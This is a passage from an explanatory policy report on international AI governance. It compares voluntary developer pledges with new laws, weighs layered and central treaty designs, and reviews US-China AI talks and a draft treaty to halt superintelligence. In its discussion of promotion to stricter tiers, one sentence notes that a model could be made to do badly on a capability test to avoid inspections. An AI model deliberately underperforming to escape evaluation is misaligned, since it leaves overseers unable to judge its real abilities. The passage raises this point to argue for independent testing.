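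Under consensus, members that want more can block an agreement as easily as those that want less. The conference still adopted many smaller decisions, but it didn't agree on guidance for what national pledges should contain. That guidance matters because countries can't easily compare pledges written in different ways. The conference also postponed a decision on the rules for making decisions in the talks. Global Issues' *Guterres laments COP31 outcome, urges climate justice from Barbados* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres lamented the outcome the day before the Bridgetown summit on AI.

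### Have thin AI commitments led to deeper ones?

A shallow agreement can make a deeper one easier to reach, because members get used to sharing information, build expertise and find that a duty is less burdensome than they feared. But the shallow agreement can also become a substitute, because governments can claim to have dealt with the problem and companies can point to their promises when they argue against a law.

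Developers' voluntary commitments are a partial test, since some are now several years old. The table compares promises that companies made to the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024 with the EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law, known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026:

| Voluntary promise | EU law | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for serious dangers (2023) | Required for the most advanced models | Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments |
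| Share information about risks (2023) | Developers must report serious incidents | Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Protect model weights (2023) | Adequate cybersecurity required | Large developers must describe their protections and follow the description |
| Publish a safety plan (2024) | The Code of Practice, which is voluntary, includes a plan for the regulator | Large developers must publish a plan and follow it |
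| Stop if risk exceeds the company's own limit (2024) | No fixed limit, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | No fixed limit |

New York passed a similar law in December 2025, which gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Most of the promises to test and disclose have become legal duties in at least one large market within about three years. These duties may change little for a company that was already keeping its promises, but they bind companies that never made any, and they make it harder to stop testing and disclosing.

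Promises of restraint have fared worse. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made theirs depend partly on what rivals do. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team doing this research less than a year later, and press reports indicated that the team had never received close to that share. In February 2025 Google removed from its published principles a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

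California's law works much like an escape clause. A large developer may weaken its safety plan, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement does little to deter a company whose customers don't read safety plans, but it deters more if investors, insurers or regulators read them.

It is hard to tell whether the voluntary promises caused the laws. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the White House commitments, although lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models later. In California, the legislature passed a deeper bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. The governor vetoed it in 2024 and a year later signed the shallower law, without which California might have had no law at all.

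Legal duties can disappear as well. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of very large models to report their safety tests to the government, which turned part of a voluntary promise into an obligation. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The Paris Call is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed three years earlier, but the United States and China signed only the Bletchley Declaration.

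### Reviewing agreements at the speed of AI

Three years from promise to law is fast compared with other regimes. The trading system took 47 years to get from the GATT to the WTO. But ChatGPT did not exist five years ago, so the usual five-year interval between pledges under the Paris Agreement may be too long for AI.

Faster change also makes it harder to predict how burdensome the rules will become, so states will want more flexibility just when a temporary lapse could do more damage. Institutions could make rules easier to tighten than to loosen. In the example of the eleven states, the three-quarters rule protected the strict limit from newcomers, but it would also have prevented members from tightening it if they discovered a new danger. Tightening a rule could instead require a simple majority, while loosening one could require three-quarters of the votes and six months' notice. Some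 states would hesitate to join on those terms. A right to refuse a new duty within a fixed period might reassure them, but it would make cooperation somewhat shallower.

Members can also agree on later steps in advance. They might decide now that once any member's model passes a particular test of AI research ability, every model that capable must undergo outside evaluation. Members would then avoid reopening negotiations when the leading developer had most to lose. Governments may also more readily accept a duty they consider unlikely to apply, so those that doubt the danger should have little objection.

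The difficulty is deciding when the condition has been met. In 2026, estimates of how much Anthropic's research had sped up were just below the doubling that can trigger its promises to delay. When a small difference matters this much, members would need to agree beforehand on how to measure the speedup, and someone other than the developer would have to make the final decision.

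## Combining a wide agreement with smaller, stricter ones

Most states have no frontier developer, so they could add little to a dispute over how much AI has sped up one company's research, though a wrong answer might harm them too. A layered design therefore gives them different duties from the leading states. Nearly everyone joins a wide agreement to share definitions, incident reports and warnings. The few parties with the most capable systems also join a stricter one, accepting limits on their work and letting others inspect it.

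### How much a second layer adds

In the example of twenty developers, each has a 2% yearly risk of causing a disaster. Suppose fifteen accept the thin terms, which lower each one's risk to 0.2%, and the five leaders among them also accept the strict terms, which lower it to 0.02%. The table compares the risk that remains over a year under both agreements together with the risk under either alone.

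| | All twenty are dangerous | Only the five leaders are | The others catch up after four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin agreement of fifteen | 12.3% | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| Strict agreement of five | 26.2% | 0.1% | 18.4% |
| Both layers | 11.5% | 0.1% | 7.8% |

Using both layers is never worse than using one, so negotiators don't have to know how fast the ability will spread. Most of the remaining 11.5% risk comes from the five developers that have joined neither layer. If they accepted even the thin terms, the risk would fall to 3.1%, while moving the ten outer members to the strict terms would lower it only to 9.9%.

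But this example assumes that the thin terms reduce risk a lot. If the outer members only exchanged reports, and this cut each one's risk from 2% to 1.6%, the total risk with both layers would be 23.1% when all twenty are dangerous, not much better than with the strict agreement alone. The leaders might also refuse strict terms while rivals close behind them accept weaker ones.

### What has to pass between the layers

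Information has to travel both ways between inner and outer members. A bank in Brazil may be the first to notice that criminals have got past a model's safeguards, but only the developer can repair them. The inner members can send out warnings and testing methods, but they can't share everything, since details of a new attack would help attackers and a full training record would reveal trade secrets. Outer members would often have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence. They might trust it more if they could choose a few observers to see the evidence for them.

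The inner group also needs the others' goodwill, because it will want them to report chip smuggling and refuse uninspected models. Governments are less likely to help enforce rules they had no say in. Oweke gives the example of international taxation, where many developing countries consider the rules negotiated at the OECD unfair and are now pursuing a UN convention instead. He sees their interest in a UN role in AI as an attempt to avoid repeating that experience.

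Finally, a layered agreement needs a rule for when a party has to move from the wide layer to the strict one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has two classes of member but no way to move up. It recognises only the five states that exploded a device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. The other members gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, partly in return for a promise that the five would negotiate disarmament. India called the treaty discriminatory, never joined and tested a device in 1974. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has signed. The Basel Committee, which sets banking standards, was more flexible. In 2009, after the financial crisis, it grew from 13 jurisdictions to 27, adding China, India and Brazil among others.

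An AI agreement could use capability to decide which members are promoted to a stricter tier. For example, a developer whose model showed dangerous ability on an agreed test might have sixty days to accept inspections. A developer could avoid inspections by making its model do badly, so someone else would have to run the test. If promotion also brought a vote on the rules, it would reward a state for building something dangerous. It would be safer to base duties on capability and votes on something else, such as a good record of reporting.

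### Easy forums, double work and resentment

When several agreements exist, a party can choose the one that suits it best, which political scientists call forum shopping. This doesn't always weaken the rules. In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries moved negotiations on patents and copyright from the UN's intellectual property agency to the world trade talks, where they had more leverage, and got stricter rules. Canada and its partners left deadlocked UN talks on landmines and completed a full ban in 1997, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In AI, the danger is that a state or company joins the least demanding arrangement and cites its membership as a reason to refuse the others. Google and Meta already belong to the White House accord but not the Paris Call, though not necessarily for this reason. Shared definitions would at least let outsiders compare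 what each arrangement requires.

Overlapping agreements also duplicate work. A company may have to report the same serious incident separately in California, New York and the European Union. Large companies can manage this, but small ones and small governments struggle. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a paradox in which AI has many international frameworks, yet only a few states take an active and continuous part in the most significant ones. A ministry with two AI specialists can't send them to every meeting, so even a forum that is open to everyone may exclude it in practice.

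### One central body or many overlapping ones

Robert Keohane and David Victor defended loosely linked institutions in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). They observed that governments' efforts to deal with climate change had grown into a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with nobody in charge of the whole, rather than one comprehensive system. The Montreal Protocol is part of this complex because the chemicals it phased out also warm the climate.

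Keohane and Victor argue that such a complex can be easier to achieve than a single treaty and can work better. Governments can use different rules for different problems and change one part without renegotiating the rest. This flexibility is especially useful when nobody is sure what will work and governments differ widely in what they want and can do. But success isn't guaranteed, because the parts can also conflict or leave nobody accountable.

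Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp applied the question to AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), drawing on the history of trade, environmental and security institutions. They expect a single body to have more political power and to make it easier for states to take part, because states would have fewer meetings to attend. But it would be slow to create and hard to change, and it would face the trade-off between breadth and depth most severely. They find that forum shopping could help or harm AI governance. They conclude that a well-designed central body could be beneficial but a bad one might be worse than fragmentation, and they recommend watching whether the separate institutions organise themselves.

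Six years on, there are more institutions, but little coordination among them. Natorski cites a survey that had counted 47 proposals for international AI institutions by 2023. According to Chatham House, the UN's scientific panel on AI found more than 40 types of governance instrument, most voluntary and run by companies. Some initiatives build on others, as the Paris Call does on the Seoul commitments. But no collection of institutions has yet brought American and Chinese developers under the same inspections, and a central body would also have failed to do so if either government had refused to join.

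Centralising suits some tasks better than others. One shared definition of an incident is better than fifty, and a government gives up little by adopting it. Strict limits on training become harder to adopt with each additional member that has a veto. A layered design can therefore have one central forum for definitions and reports, and smaller groups for limits on training.

### The UN's Dialogue of Dialogues and scientific panel

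The United Nations is the obvious place for a wide agreement because every state already belongs. Its scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance grew out of the 2024 Global Digital Compact. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and report on what researchers know, without prescribing policy. States don't have to test or limit any AI systems, or even accept the panel's findings.

The panel's preliminary report, which informed the Geneva meeting in July 2026, identified a lack of robust ways to evaluate autonomous AI agents, along with harms such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Findings like these could matter more than one would expect from such small duties, because governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a source they all trust could narrow that disagreement. But the companies hold much of the best evidence. Shared facts also have limits, as climate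 change shows. The UN's climate panel has reported since 1990, and emissions have kept rising.

The Geneva meeting produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives through a UN partnerships hub without creating a world regulator. Smaller coalitions could work on their own priorities within this network. One group of countries might pool computing power, and another might write a standard for detecting deepfakes that others could adopt. Costa Rica suggested that countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, starting with shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and evaluation methods that work in several languages.

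Chatham House thinks these steps are possible even as geopolitical tension grows, because they are technical. It warns that the approach could add to the fragmentation it is meant to reduce if it is handled badly. The next secretary-general can't abolish the Dialogue, which the General Assembly created, but could neglect it.

It could also become much more than a place to talk. Oweke expects member states to review the Compact between October 2027 and August 2028, when they could start negotiating a treaty on AI or end the effort. By October 2027, followers now three to eight months behind the frontier will probably have overtaken today's best models, so any stricter agreement would have to start without waiting for the UN.

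### What the United States and China have written down

The United States and China are the two countries best placed to form a smaller, stricter agreement, but so far they have agreed mainly to talk. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

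President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they added a channel for reporting AI incidents, which both governments put in writing (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The American fact sheet didn't define "incident" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Two months later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

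The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish such guardrails but didn't describe them. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without human involvement. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither agreement. It reports that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, which is a proposal and not a joint commitment.

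| Understanding | Where it is recorded | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Statements by both governments | Any duty beyond meeting |
| Channel for AI incidents | Statements by both governments | A definition of an incident, who staffs the channel and what follows an alert |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent's prepared speech of 10 November, as something he expected | Any sign that the exchange has begun |
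| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent's interview | A text, Chinese confirmation and a definition of "major" |
| "Minimum guardrails" | A press report | The guardrails |

The leaders could make written commitments when they wanted to. On the same day, Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia issued a written declaration on UN reform, oil supplies, international courts and nuclear risks. Its four points, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), do not include AI.

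Also that day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That position is consistent with agreeing to a bilateral channel. When the governments announced the channel in September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The American government is thus willing to talk to its main rival but not to connect those talks to a wider agreement, and a layered design needs that connection.

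Modest steps may still be the right ones. A Chinese expert quoted by aisafetychina calls a sweeping agreement between China and the United States unrealistic and prefers narrow subjects where both clearly face the same risk. She warns that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. An incident channel could prevent this without requiring much trust between them. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some have compared such a channel to the Cold War hotline. Washington and Moscow set up that hotline in 1963 and first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles nine years later. The hotline may have contributed little to those limits, but it didn't prevent them.

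The military understanding, if both sides accept it, would cover far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Its depth depends on what "involved" means. If an officer only has to approve a plan that an AI wrote, both armed forces may already comply.

### A treaty with two deciding members

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025, is far more ambitious. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. Other powerful states could join the Council later, but the draft deliberately lets a small number of parties change the agreement so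 that it can respond quickly.

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues still aims for worldwide membership, because a narrower pause might not last. They estimate that an American pause alone might last six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. Other states would have the agreement's duties but no vote on its council. A reluctant state could refuse to join but couldn't weaken the rules, which removes one cause of the trade-off between breadth and depth. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to bring in nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where those offers fail.

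The duties would be very deep:

- The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that many.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
- Certain research into better training methods would be illegal.

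The limits on chips help enforce the limits on training. If an H100 performs about 10^15 useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the higher one. Someone who secretly linked ten such groups could reach the higher threshold in about ten weeks, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden chips. The ban on research is meant to prevent the discovery of better methods, which could make a model trained below the threshold much more capable than today's.

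Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the world would forgo some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the controls could create some openings for authoritarian rule. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these drawbacks. A government that accepts that figure has a good reason to prefer the treaty to an incident channel, but one that thinks the danger is slight would see joining as giving up an industry for no benefit.

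They also accept that the political will does not exist today, and include a plan for reaching the treaty in stages. Legitimacy seems a harder problem than they acknowledge. Other states would have to outlaw some of their own research and let inspectors count their chips, under rules that two governments could change. Most states accepted something similar in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the resentment has lasted for decades. If either leading power withdrew, the other would have little reason to continue.

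### What each design needs to be true

| Design | What has to be true | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| One central body | Governments can agree on its powers before AI outgrows them, and both leading powers join | Terms weak enough to suit everyone, or a poor structure that is hard to change |
| Loosely linked institutions | The parts fit together with nobody in charge, and the world can survive what falls between them | One reckless developer that belongs to none of them |
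| Layered agreement | A few parties can cause the worst harm, they will accept limits, and promotion keeps pace with the followers | The leaders join only the wide layer |
| Halt led by two powers | Both governments fear superintelligence more than they fear each other, and dangerous training still needs many chips | Either power leaves, or developers learn to train with far fewer chips |

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the world could recover from a serious failure. Keohane and Victor value loosely linked institutions partly because governments can try different rules and change the ones that don't work. That is a sensible way to deal with fraud or biased hiring systems, but a poor way to deal with superintelligence if Scher and colleagues are right, since nobody could correct the first fatal mistake. A government could reasonably want a loose arrangement for most AI problems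 and a strict one for the few it thinks could be irreversible.

The layered design depends most on timing. The UN panel, the network of government testers and the national reporting laws already form part of the wide layer, but the strict layer has no members. If the leaders wait until their followers have the same dangerous abilities, they will have to get many more developers to accept strict terms, which will be much harder.

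Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they published a definition of an AI incident there, other countries could use it in their own reporting rules without a new treaty or the American government having to accept global regulation.
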